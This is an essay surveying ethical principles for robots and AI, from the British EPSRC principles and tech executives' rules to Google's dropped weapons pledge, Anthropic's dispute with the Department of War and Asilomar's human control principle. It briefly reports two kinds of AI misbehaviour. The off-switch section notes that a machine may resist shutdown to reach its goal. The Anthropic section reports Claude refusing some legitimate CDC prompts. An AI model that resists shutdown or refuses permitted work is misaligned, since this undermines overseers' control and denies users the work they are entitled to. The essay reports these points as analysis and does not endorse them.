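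Müller's broader complaint was that the principles mix legal obligations with ethical demands. A manufacturer might read the safety principle as advice, when product law already requires it to make safe products and punishes it if it doesn't. Readers also cannot tell where the drafters want more than the law requires. Edwards had answered a similar objection in 2010. She agreed that her three rules added nothing to the law, though she thought the two later ones did "a little". They were meant as a blueprint for designers and users and, above all, as reassurance for the public, and she was happy for people to call them a charter or a code of conduct. That is a fair answer to the legal objection, but it is less help to an engineer whose employer asks for something legal but unethical, because only the transparency principle and the ban on self-defence clearly go beyond the law.

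### The national security exception

Boden and colleagues defended the weapons principle by comparing robots with knives and guns. A knife can spread butter or stab someone. Farmers use guns to kill vermin, but killing people with them outside warfare is clearly wrong. Most societies do not ban either, but control them where public safety requires it. The drafters accepted that someone creative could use almost any robot for violence, so their rule concerns what the robot is designed to do.

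Under this rule, a designer may build a kitchen robot that handles knives, even though somebody could misuse it. A designer should not build an armed guard for a shopping centre, but may build the same machine for an army. Edwards's draft mentioned only killing, and the added words "or harm" extend the rule to robots that would injure people without killing them. The word "humans" was also new. A reader of Edwards's blog had noticed that her wording would rule out automated abattoirs and machines for assisted suicide and executions. The final text allows automated abattoirs but not the other two.

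The comparison with guns supports controls on robots better than it supports this rule. European countries let private people hold licensed handguns, as Müller noted, and regulate who may buy them. For robots, the drafters went further and opposed the design itself. Their actual reason was public trust. They accepted that the rule would limit what companies could sell, but thought it essential if people were to accept robots as safe in civil society.

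The exception drew criticism at once. A reader of Winfield's blog objected that "interests of national security" could mean anything, depending on one's politics. Winfield replied that the exception was the part he was "least happy with" and that it had caused much debate. He called it a pragmatic compromise, because armed forces were already using robots as weapons and, without it, roboticists who did military work might have rejected all five principles from the outset.

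Bryson similarly said that most of those present wanted a pacifist rule, but others persuaded them that the list would have less influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. She added that Britain was the world's sixth-largest arms dealer in 2014, and that practical policy has to consider a government's security and industry.

These are good reasons for wanting the principles to be popular, but they do not show that the exception is right. Noel Sharkey's *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017) challenged the exception on ethical and legal grounds, concentrating on security and armed conflict. Müller objected from the other side, arguing that the principle, with its exception, essentially restates European law, which already limits weapons of war to the state. Since designing weapons is legal and arguably ethical, anyone who wants a special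 rule for robotic weapons needs to justify it.

The principle does go beyond that law if it keeps armed robots out of policing. Its text does not mention the police or define "national security". In a note she added in 2023, Bryson interpreted it as allowing lethal robots only in war, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. That reasoning is incomplete, since police in many countries may also use lethal force to protect others. Müller thought a ban on police use would exceed both current law and generally accepted ethics.

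The exception applies only to the weapons principle. An engineer on a military project could still cite the compliance principle, which refers to existing laws and fundamental rights, to refuse to build a weapon whose use would be unlawful. The principles give that engineer no ground for refusing to build a lawful weapon.

### Are robots just tools?

In *Robots are not just tools*, Tony Prescott (2017) criticized the short factual statements that open most of the principles. Prescott, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, disclosed that he also directs a company that develops companion and assistive robots.

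Prescott wrote that it is easy to agree that robots are multi-use tools, but that the commentary on the compliance principle calls them "just tools". This stronger wording means that robots cannot also belong to another category, such as companions. A companion is normally a person or an animal with whom somebody has an emotional bond, and engineers are working hard on robots meant to be companions. Prescott thought the commentary moved, without saying so, from what most robots are now to what robots must always be.

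He then set out four possibilities by combining two questions: whether robots are only tools, and whether people see them that way.

1. Robots are only tools, and people see them so unless a deceptive design misleads them. In Prescott's view the principles cover only this case.
2. Robots are only tools, but people attribute feelings or intentions to them however plainly they look like machines.
3. Robots have significant psychological capacities, and people overlook them. People might then cause suffering without knowing it.
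4. Robots have such capacities, and people recognise them.

Prescott had evidence for the second case. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. Owners of Sony's Aibo robot dogs have mourned them. People can also respond emotionally without being fooled, as they do at the cinema. So making a robot's machine nature visible may not change how people feel about it or treat it.

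This is a strong objection to the semi-legal transparency principle if the aim is to stop people becoming attached to machines, but it has little force against the plain version. A company that tells a widow her robot dog will be sad unless she buys an upgrade is exploiting an illusion, whether or not she knows the dog is a machine. Winfield's 2011 explanation also fits the plain version better, because he expected some adults to want the fullest possible illusion and worried mainly about children and people with cognitive impairments, who might be less able to recognise it. Boden and colleagues said this was the hardest rule to word. They wanted a way for people to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, possibly a bar code on the robot or a register describing what it does. Either would inform people without requiring them to give up their attachment to the robot.

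One objection was that some robots need to deceive, for instance to make a depressed person feel less lonely. Bryson replied that somebody should test this. She doubted that deception was necessary, because people become attached to fictional characters and to objects that obviously cannot think. If experiments showed that it was, people could debate its benefits and drawbacks. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that a care robot that pretends to care is deceptive, and therefore problematic unless the gain is large enough to outweigh the deception.

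Bryson and Prescott disagree most about his third and fourth cases. Bryson answered that AI is an artefact by definition. That is true, but a manufactured thing could still be able to suffer. Her better argument is that robots have owners and owning persons is wrong, so manufacturers should not build robots that are like persons to sell. In the published version of her defence, Bryson (2017) added that the group had not designed the principles for every conceivable robot. They serve partly as specifications for robots that can enter British society and law as legal products.

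With that limit, "robots are tools" becomes a decision about what to allow on the market, and Prescott's demand for proof becomes less compelling. His worry about overlooking a capacity remains, because a manufacturer could break Bryson's rule without noticing. He thought ethicists should be asking how anyone would know whether a robot had such a capacity.

Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, agreed that humans, not robots, are responsible, but complained that the drafters neither justified this claim nor drew any conclusions from it. She argued that human morality grows out of a biological capacity to care about oneself and one's kin, whereas a robot does not mind losing a wheel. Robots also depend on people who design or train them and decide to deploy them. She concluded that robots should not be given roles that call for moral judgement, such as a teacher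 deciding when to restrain a child or a carer deciding when to stop an old person from doing something risky. Her doubts about what robots could learn predate today's language models. Her argument for keeping certain decisions with humans, if only humans can be responsible, has held up better, but the principles do not list any such decisions.

### Safe for which task?

Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, asked what "safety" means in the safety principle. Someone told only that they are going to a picnic on a hot day might think swimwear and sunscreen are all they need to be safe. If the picnic is a televised diplomatic event at the White House, they have misunderstood the task and missed the real danger.

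Boddington's main example is a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink. Dehydration is common on wards and can leave patients confused, and some patients struggle to reach or hold a cup. Even if the robot never spills, scalds anyone or gives too much, patients who drink more may wet the bed more often, so staff fit catheters, and some patients become incontinent, which they rarely recover from. They may then need specialist accommodation and stay in hospital until somebody finds it. Others fall on their way to the toilet. The ward is then less safe even though every part of the robot works. Boddington thought such trouble would be worst where a robot was very good at its task and did it in place of a person.

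The example is hypothetical, but it shows a gap in the principle, which concerns how designers make a product. Murphy and Woods's deployment law would apply to the problem more easily, because it also covers how the ward uses the robot. Boddington wanted the British principles to call for testing robots where they will be used and for discussion between roboticists and users. She also wanted robots to comply with, besides the law, local rules and norms such as a hospital's standards for treating patients with dignity.

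She also argued that a robot cannot be responsible for its work, so when it takes over from a health care assistant, the assistant's responsibility has to go to somebody else, or people may lose sight of it. A mistake once considered careless may come to be seen as difficulty with a machine. Managers and auditors may not know everything that low-paid staff do while helping a patient to drink, so they may be unable to reassign all of it.

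Boden and colleagues offered a partial answer in the responsibility principle. They preferred to treat robots like cars, which in Britain have a registered keeper, rather than like dogs, which then needed no registered owner. A register or a searchable online licence could name the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot. Designers and users could still share liability, but an injured person would have "a place to start". Bryson argued that the owner of a robot embedded in the wall of a house should be as easy to trace as the owner of a crashed car. She thought that mandatory licensing of drones in some countries had already shown the group to be right.

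A register works well for that robot, but the drinking robot does not collide with anything, and by the time a patient is incontinent, nobody may connect the condition with the machine. Knowing who owns the robot would not establish whether the designer, the hospital or the ward manager should have foreseen the problem. Boddington doubted that naming a single responsible person in such a setting was realistic, and Müller likewise noted that a manufacturer, a seller and a user can all be liable at once.

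### Review and influence

In April 2016 the AISB, the British society for AI research, held a workshop in Sheffield to reassess the principles. Prescott chaired it, and Winfield and Bryson were among the organisers. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical Principles of Robotics*, reported that participants voted on 14 amendments, additions or reflections, adopted nine, and agreed unanimously that somebody should amend the principles "through a thorough and inclusive process". The text published in *Connection Science* a year later was still the 2011 one, because its authors wanted the original on record. Bryson also thought policy documents should be hard to change.

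The principles are soft law, and Bryson was at first unsure whether a web page by a group of experts counted as policy, but she decided that anything that guides action does. By that definition, their clearest success was British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots published in April 2016. Bryson (2016) wrote that the principles had heavily influenced the standard, which listed deception, intentional or not, and anthropomorphism among the ethical hazards. She gave much of the credit to Winfield, who sat on the group that wrote it. Evidence of other influence is weaker. An article on research priorities for AI by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark cited the principles in 2015, and in 2017 the European Parliament took the same position as the principles, that humans are the responsible agents.

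In her 2023 note, Bryson claimed that the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are the five British principles in a slightly different order. She credited the OECD with important improvements, such as mentioning sustainability. The main difference she saw was that the OECD had replaced the rule about weapons with one about human wellbeing, which she thought the British group had left implicit. The other four principles do cover similar ground, but a resemblance between two short lists about law, safety, transparency and accountability is weak evidence that one came from the other. A ban on designing most weapons also differs from a commitment to wellbeing.

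The British list still appears in guides to the field. Robohub's round-up lists it right after Murphy and Woods's laws, and Andra Keay, in *The 5 Laws of Robotics*, recommends both the 2017 text and Bryson's defence of it. In 2025 and 2026, the most visible debate has been over deception. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) distinguishes degrees of deception, whereas the British drafters set one limit, against exploiting vulnerable users. The paper cites the OECD's principles among general statements of principle. Legislators have since written disclosure rules into law. Winfield still works on the subject, and Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (March 2026) featured him on new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

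## Rules for AI published by technology executives, 2015 to 2017

Between December 2015 and September 2017, senior figures at Google, Microsoft, IBM and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published their own lists of rules for AI. They led organisations that built AI, so they could make their staff follow the rules or abandon the rules altogether, whereas most of the British drafters were academics who could only recommend their principles to others.

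### The four lists

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Jared Cohen, director of the think tank Google Ideas, wrote the earliest list for the 28 December 2015 issue of Time. They drew on the work of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and addressed three principles to the "makers of AI":

- AI "should benefit the many, not the few".
- Research and development "should be open, responsible and socially engaged", with a say for philosophers, activists and people whose industries will change.
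- Designers "should establish best practices to avoid undesirable outcomes".

Schmidt and Cohen explained the principle about designers in most detail. They wanted designers to ask whether a system does what people need, whether it has the right training data and whether it might have side effects, and to have a plan for correcting them. They also wanted verification systems to check that an AI is "doing what it was built to do". Such a check catches malfunctions, but it would pass a working system built for a bad purpose.

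Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published "The Partnership of the Future" in the online magazine *Slate* in June 2016. Boyle, in *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, described it as "taking a page" from Asimov. Digital Trends' *Microsoft CEO's 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)* quotes Nadella's summary of Asimov's laws, which leaves out their ranking, the part that lets Asimov's robots refuse an order. Nadella's six rules for AI do not restore it:

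1. AI "must be designed to assist humanity".
2. It "must be transparent".
3. It "must maximize efficiencies without destroying the dignity of people".
4. It "must be designed for intelligent privacy".
5. It "must have algorithmic accountability so that humans can undo unintended harm".
6. It "must guard against bias", so that nobody can use "the wrong heuristics" to discriminate.

Nadella added four "musts" for humans: empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. These are mostly qualities that people will need in a world with AI, not instructions for using it. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's CEO Has Come Up With His Own AI Safety Rules* called the essay "extremely vague" and asked what "intelligent" privacy was. It preferred a paper that Google engineers had published the same month, whose five safety principles were modest but came with examples about a cleaning robot. Most of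 Nadella's six rules for AI are indeed vague. The rule about undoing harm is more definite, because an engineer can test whether people can reset or reprogram a system after something unforeseen happens.

Ginni Rometty, the chief executive of IBM, presented her principles in January 2017 at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. According to Zillman (2017), in *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover*, she was also trying to calm fears that AI would displace human workers entirely. She preferred the word "cognitive" to "artificial intelligence", which she thought carried baggage. IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era* gives the text under three headings:

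- Purpose: IBM's AI exists to "augment human intelligence".
- Transparency: IBM will make clear when and why it uses AI, where the main data and expertise come from and how it trains its systems. Clients own their business models and intellectual property.
- Skills: IBM will help students, workers and citizens learn to work with these systems.

Rometty's principles apply only to IBM, so they are narrower than the other lists but easier to check. Zillman pointed out that Rometty's assurances could hold everywhere only if other companies shared her outlook.

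Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, published his rules in the *New York Times* in September 2017, in an article that The Community Voice, a newspaper in Wichita, Kansas, reprinted. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had just urged American state governors to regulate AI "before it's too late". Etzioni thought Musk was confusing science with science fiction, but he accepted that AI raised real concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. He quoted Asimov's three laws in full, called them "elegant but ambiguous" because it is unclear what counts as harm, and proposed three rules that he considered more concrete:

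- An AI system has to comply with "the full gamut of laws that apply to its human operator".
- It "must clearly disclose that it is not human".
- It "cannot retain or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source".

Etzioni illustrated the disclosure rule with Jill Watson, a program used as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016. Students mistook it for a human. Legislators have since enacted disclosure rules of this kind. For the confidentiality rule, Etzioni mentioned smart speakers, talking dolls and cleaning robots that map people's homes.

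### What the authors meant by control

All four lists, or the articles around them, promise human control, but each author had something different in mind.

| Authors | Who has to follow the rules | Human control | Responsibility for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Cohen | Makers of AI | AI systems are "tools that humans control" | Not covered |
| Nadella | Designers of AI, and people in general | People can "undo unintended harm" | Humans need "judgment and accountability" |
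| Rometty | IBM | Systems "will and should remain within human control" | Not covered |
| Etzioni | Operators, and the lawmakers who set their duties | An "impregnable 'off switch'" | The operator cannot blame the AI |

Schmidt and Cohen's phrase describes what they believed they were building but does not tell a designer how to keep the description true. Rometty combined a forecast with a demand. IBM's text also predicts that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and part of that prediction has not held up if agency means acting without step-by-step direction. In 2026, an American judge recorded as an undisputed fact that the language model Claude can carry out tasks autonomously. Rometty's forecast is therefore no longer a safe assumption, and she gave no method for meeting her demand.

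Nadella and Etzioni both asked for things that engineers can build, and neither replaces the other. If an AI agent starts paying invoices into the wrong account, Etzioni's off switch prevents the next payment but does not bring back the money already sent. A way of reversing payments, as Nadella's rule requires, might recover the money but does not stop the agent. Nadella's rule is weakest when harm cannot be undone, and Asimov's First Law was strictest about such harm.

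Neither author specified who should have this power. The British drafters had suggested off-switches partly to protect a patient against the hospital that runs a care robot. If only the operator can use Etzioni's switch, it doesn't protect that patient. If anyone can, a burglar can easily disable a robot guard, a problem Clarke noticed in Asimov's stories. Etzioni also didn't specify what an "impregnable" switch has to withstand. He may have meant tampering by people, but a machine may also resist being switched off if that would stop it from reaching its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later wrote principles centred on this problem.

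Etzioni mentioned the off switch in his introduction, alongside a statement that "A.I. should not be weaponized", rather than in his three rules. He gave no details of either.

### The operator's law as the limit

None of the four lists covers when a machine should refuse an order. Etzioni came closest by replacing Asimov's ban on harm with a requirement that AI follow the laws that apply to its operator. He did not want AI to engage in cyberbullying or stock manipulation, entrap people for the FBI, drive through red lights or serve as a weapon that violates international treaties.

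Suppose a passenger tells a driverless car to go through a red light at an empty junction. Asimov's robot would have to work out whether anybody might get hurt, and would obey if it decided that nobody could. Under Etzioni's rule, crossing is illegal whether or not anybody might get hurt, but the rule does not require the car to refuse. The maker could build the car so that it won't cross, or the car could cross and the operator could pay the fine. Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, had made a proposal that would fill this gap. UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values* (2016) explains that they wanted separate AI systems to oversee working AI and make sure that it kept to laws and ethical norms. Etzioni's three rules do not mention these guardians.

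The rule is clearer about responsibility. Etzioni wanted to amend the common law so that people could not escape liability by arguing that they could neither understand nor foresee what their system did. He wrote that "My A.I. did it" should not excuse illegal behaviour. This goes further than the British responsibility principle, which requires only that people can find out who is responsible. However, the rule does not divide blame between the operator and the company that built the system, which matters when a hospital uses software it cannot inspect.

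Etzioni's rule holds a machine to the law that applies to its operator, so the machine inherits the operator's permissions as well as its duties. An army's machine may therefore do things that a shop's may not. The rule also allows a machine to follow harmful orders that are legal. Asimov's robot would refuse to help a landlord evict a sick tenant in winter if it expected the tenant to suffer, but a system under Etzioni's rule could draft the notice if the eviction was lawful.

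The confidentiality rule does protect people against some lawful orders, because it depends on the consent of whoever supplied the information. If an operator told a smart speaker to hand over a visitor's conversation, the rule would forbid this without the visitor's approval, even if privacy law allowed it. Hibbard (2017) considered this the most important of the three rules in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that the *New York Times* did not print. He also thought it would be hard to live with, since people will need AI to know all about them and those they deal with in order to benefit from it.

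### Does a code change what developers do?

An executive's list can affect a product only if it changes how the people building it behave. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has this effect. The study recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

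Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure" in each of 11 situations. Some of the situations came from questions programmers had posted online, and two resembled real scandals. In one, a developer could take confidential code home, as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done. In the other, the developer could write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

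The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the university's news service, "We were unable to find any effect." Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. The result for students did not change when the researchers dropped the two who seemed not to have read the material.

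The experiment models a company's own list of rules well in one respect, because the imaginary employer had adopted the code. But each professional group had only about 50 people, too few to detect a small effect. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance. And the participants were reporting what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline. McNamara and colleagues noted that several studies in other fields had found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others had found no effect.

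Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, so the difference may arise because students who follow such news are more careful. Still, a known case with known consequences may be easier to apply than a principle.

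A code might also help employees who have already decided to refuse an unethical task, by giving them a reason to decline. McNamara and colleagues cited earlier work that lists this benefit, but their questionnaire could not measure it because no one in it opposed the respondents' decisions. There are limits to what developers can refuse, however, since they don't decide matters such as whether to sell to an army. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of a paper by Jan Gogoll and colleagues separates the ethical questions that a software engineer can settle from those that belong to business ethics. Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes give developers hardly any guidance even on their own decisions.

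### Google's weapons pledge

Google did make that decision in writing. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from an American privacy group, recounts that Google did not renew the contract and published principles that year. They were much more specific than what Schmidt and Cohen had written. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google listed four kinds of technology:

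- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Unlike the executives' lists, this gave developers grounds to refuse work whether or not it was legal. A developer could cite it if a manager proposed a weapons project.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole passage. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that it was still on the company's page on 30 January. In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google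 Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

The change matters because the old text ruled out certain products for any customer, while the new one describes a procedure that any product can go through. The same developer would now have to argue that the oversight was not "appropriate". The pledge lasted about seven years, a long time for a voluntary commitment, but Google deleted it when it no longer wanted it, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

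### The case for flexible rules

A Google spokesperson defended the change by pointing to a company blog post, which argued that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and equality (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). On this view, a company that refuses all military work leaves it to others with worse values. Etzioni made a similar argument in 2017 against slowing down AI research, because he expected China to overtake the United States.

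He also argued more generally for flexibility, describing AI as an "amorphous and rapidly developing field" that lawmakers would struggle to define. He wanted them to regulate its effects instead, such as the safety of driverless cars. IBM's failed forecast about independent agency supports his argument, since a detailed rule based on the technology of 2017 would probably have become outdated just as quickly.

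Companies can also reply that the lists were a beginning and that the serious rules are now internal. Microsoft later wrote a responsible AI standard for its own teams, which it published in 2022. Google's 2025 changes came with a progress report that describes tests by people who deliberately attack its systems, automated assessments and advice from independent experts. Some of the early language about control reached products. In NPR's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, Nadella said Microsoft had designed its assistant as "a copilot, not as an autopilot", so that "the human is in control" and treats the assistant's output as a first draft.

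This is a reasonable defence of flexible rules about methods, since testing has to change as systems change, and a company's engineers will usually know more about it than a legislature. It is a much weaker defence of Google's deletion, because a promise not to build weapons does not go out of date as the technology improves. If anything, the promise covers more as AI becomes more useful to armies. The argument about democracies gives Google a reason to have changed its mind about weapons, and it also gives outsiders a reason not to rely on such promises, because any company can change its mind.

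### The Department of War's ultimatum

A year later, another company, Anthropic, refused to change its rules when the Department of War, as the US government now calls the Department of Defense, demanded it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the department allowed much that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

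The fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

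Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

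Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and made a formal designation in early March.

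The clause that the Department demanded is very close to Etzioni's first rule. Both limit the machine's use to what the law allows its operator to do. Etzioni also wanted to keep AI out of weapons, but he had not made that one of his rules. Anthropic gave two reasons for wanting limits beyond the law. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The first reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, but the second would. It is a direct objection to using existing law as the only limit, because the law can lag behind what a machine makes easy.

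The government's best argument is that an army cannot depend on a supplier who might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, who wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said in court that the company was effectively demanding "an operational veto" and that the software might contain restrictions the government did not know about.

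Lin's findings weaken the claim about a veto. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see what the Department asked Claude or alter a model after delivery. The refusal was therefore a matter between people, although the order does describe a case of the model itself declining requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

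Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two different statutes. It has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused a law meant to counter sabotage by adversaries. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and stressed that the Department could still choose its suppliers.

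On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one that the Department could exclude Claude under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reason, that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Department considered authorised. The evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model does not fully answer this concern, because the company also trains each replacement, though the Department tests every new model before approving it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

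Both sides accept that a company may turn down the government's business. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supported the Department, agrees that a company may also criticise the government, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. The unresolved issue is how much the government may do to a company that refuses. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures Lin blocked would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A penalty of that size would make other companies hesitate to write similar limits into a contract.

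The refusal has probably not kept AI away from either use. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. By 11 September, the Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some people at competing companies disagreed with their employers' terms or at least sympathised with Anthropic's. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

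On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former US officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on Department work.

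## Human control and non-subversion in the Asilomar AI Principles (2017)

Several people who had written rules for AI, or were about to, met at Asilomar in California in early January 2017. The programme in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Eric Schmidt, Oren Etzioni, and Margaret Boden, one of the drafters of the British principles, on separate panels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, hosted the meeting to find out whether the people who build and study AI shared a vision for it, and to write that vision down.

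### A list made by survey

Before the Asilomar conference, Future of Life Institute staff compiled views on how to manage AI from published reports and drafted principles from the points where they overlapped. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes what followed. The staff surveyed attendees in advance, who suggested changes and further principles, and then revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups added several principles, improved others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The institute then surveyed everybody present on each version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

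A threshold that high lets little more than a tenth of the attendees block a principle, so it favours wording that few people mind. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who attended, said in Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017) that the principles had to be general enough for people to agree on but substantive enough that they were "not just completely empty". In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger who also attended called most of the drafts "generic platitudes". Yet guests argued over them. Some rolled their eyes, others became very emotional, and the blogger's girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Such disputes are understandable, because people can vote for the same sentence while disagreeing about what it requires.

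The 90% also covers only people the institute invited. The blogger noted that they were mostly Americans and Europeans, without the same contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Bill Hibbard attended the institute's 2015 meeting but not this one. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017), he refused to sign because the list did not call for making the purpose and means of advanced AI systems public.

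### Choosing how and whether to delegate

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Two of the ethics and values principles concern control. Principle 16, Human Control, leaves it to humans to choose "how and whether to delegate" decisions to AI, in pursuit of "human-chosen objectives".

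The human control principle doesn't specify which humans should choose what to delegate. In a hospital with a care robot, the patient, the nurse, the management and the manufacturer may want to delegate different decisions to machines. If a patient wants a nurse to set her medication and the management wants software to do it, both can cite the principle. Murphy and Woods's role law would at least have required the designer to ask who had authority over which decisions. Conn asked Greene whether each person has to make the choice or whether a company can make it for them, with buyers accepting it implicitly when they buy the product. He replied that the principle "cuts across the choices of consumers and producers" and that ideally there would be no "unknown unknowns" about what a machine decides. His answer supports telling buyers what a machine decides, but it doesn't give them a say if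 they object.

In the human control principle, "whether" lets people keep a decision away from AI altogether. "How" covers the terms of delegation, such as whether a doctor confirms every prescription or checks a sample at the end of the week. Neither word sets a minimum level of human involvement, so a commander who chooses to hand every targeting decision to a machine has complied. The separate principle on weapons would not prevent this, since it opposes only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

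The phrase "human-chosen objectives" rules out a machine that pursues goals of its own, but it allows any human's goal, including a criminal's. It is also unclear whether a person has "chosen" an objective that a machine inferred by watching them, which is how Stuart Russell, one of the conference's organisers, wanted future machines to learn what people want.

### What would break the principle?

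Greene objected that it was unclear what violating Principle 16 would mean, because people make AI systems, so somebody has in some sense delegated every decision a system makes. He then offered a reading that avoids this problem, in which people don't mind machines making decisions but want to have decided which ones. For example, nobody chooses where a walking robot puts each foot, but somebody has accepted that the robot will choose, as long as its choices don't conflict with a higher-level command.

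On this reading, a hospital could breach the principle without meaning to. It might buy software to list the patients waiting in its emergency department, and an update might make the software sort them by urgency without anybody noticing. Even if the ranking were excellent, nobody would have decided that software should do it. An inspector could look for such breaches by asking an operator for a list of the decisions its system makes and comparing it with what the system does.

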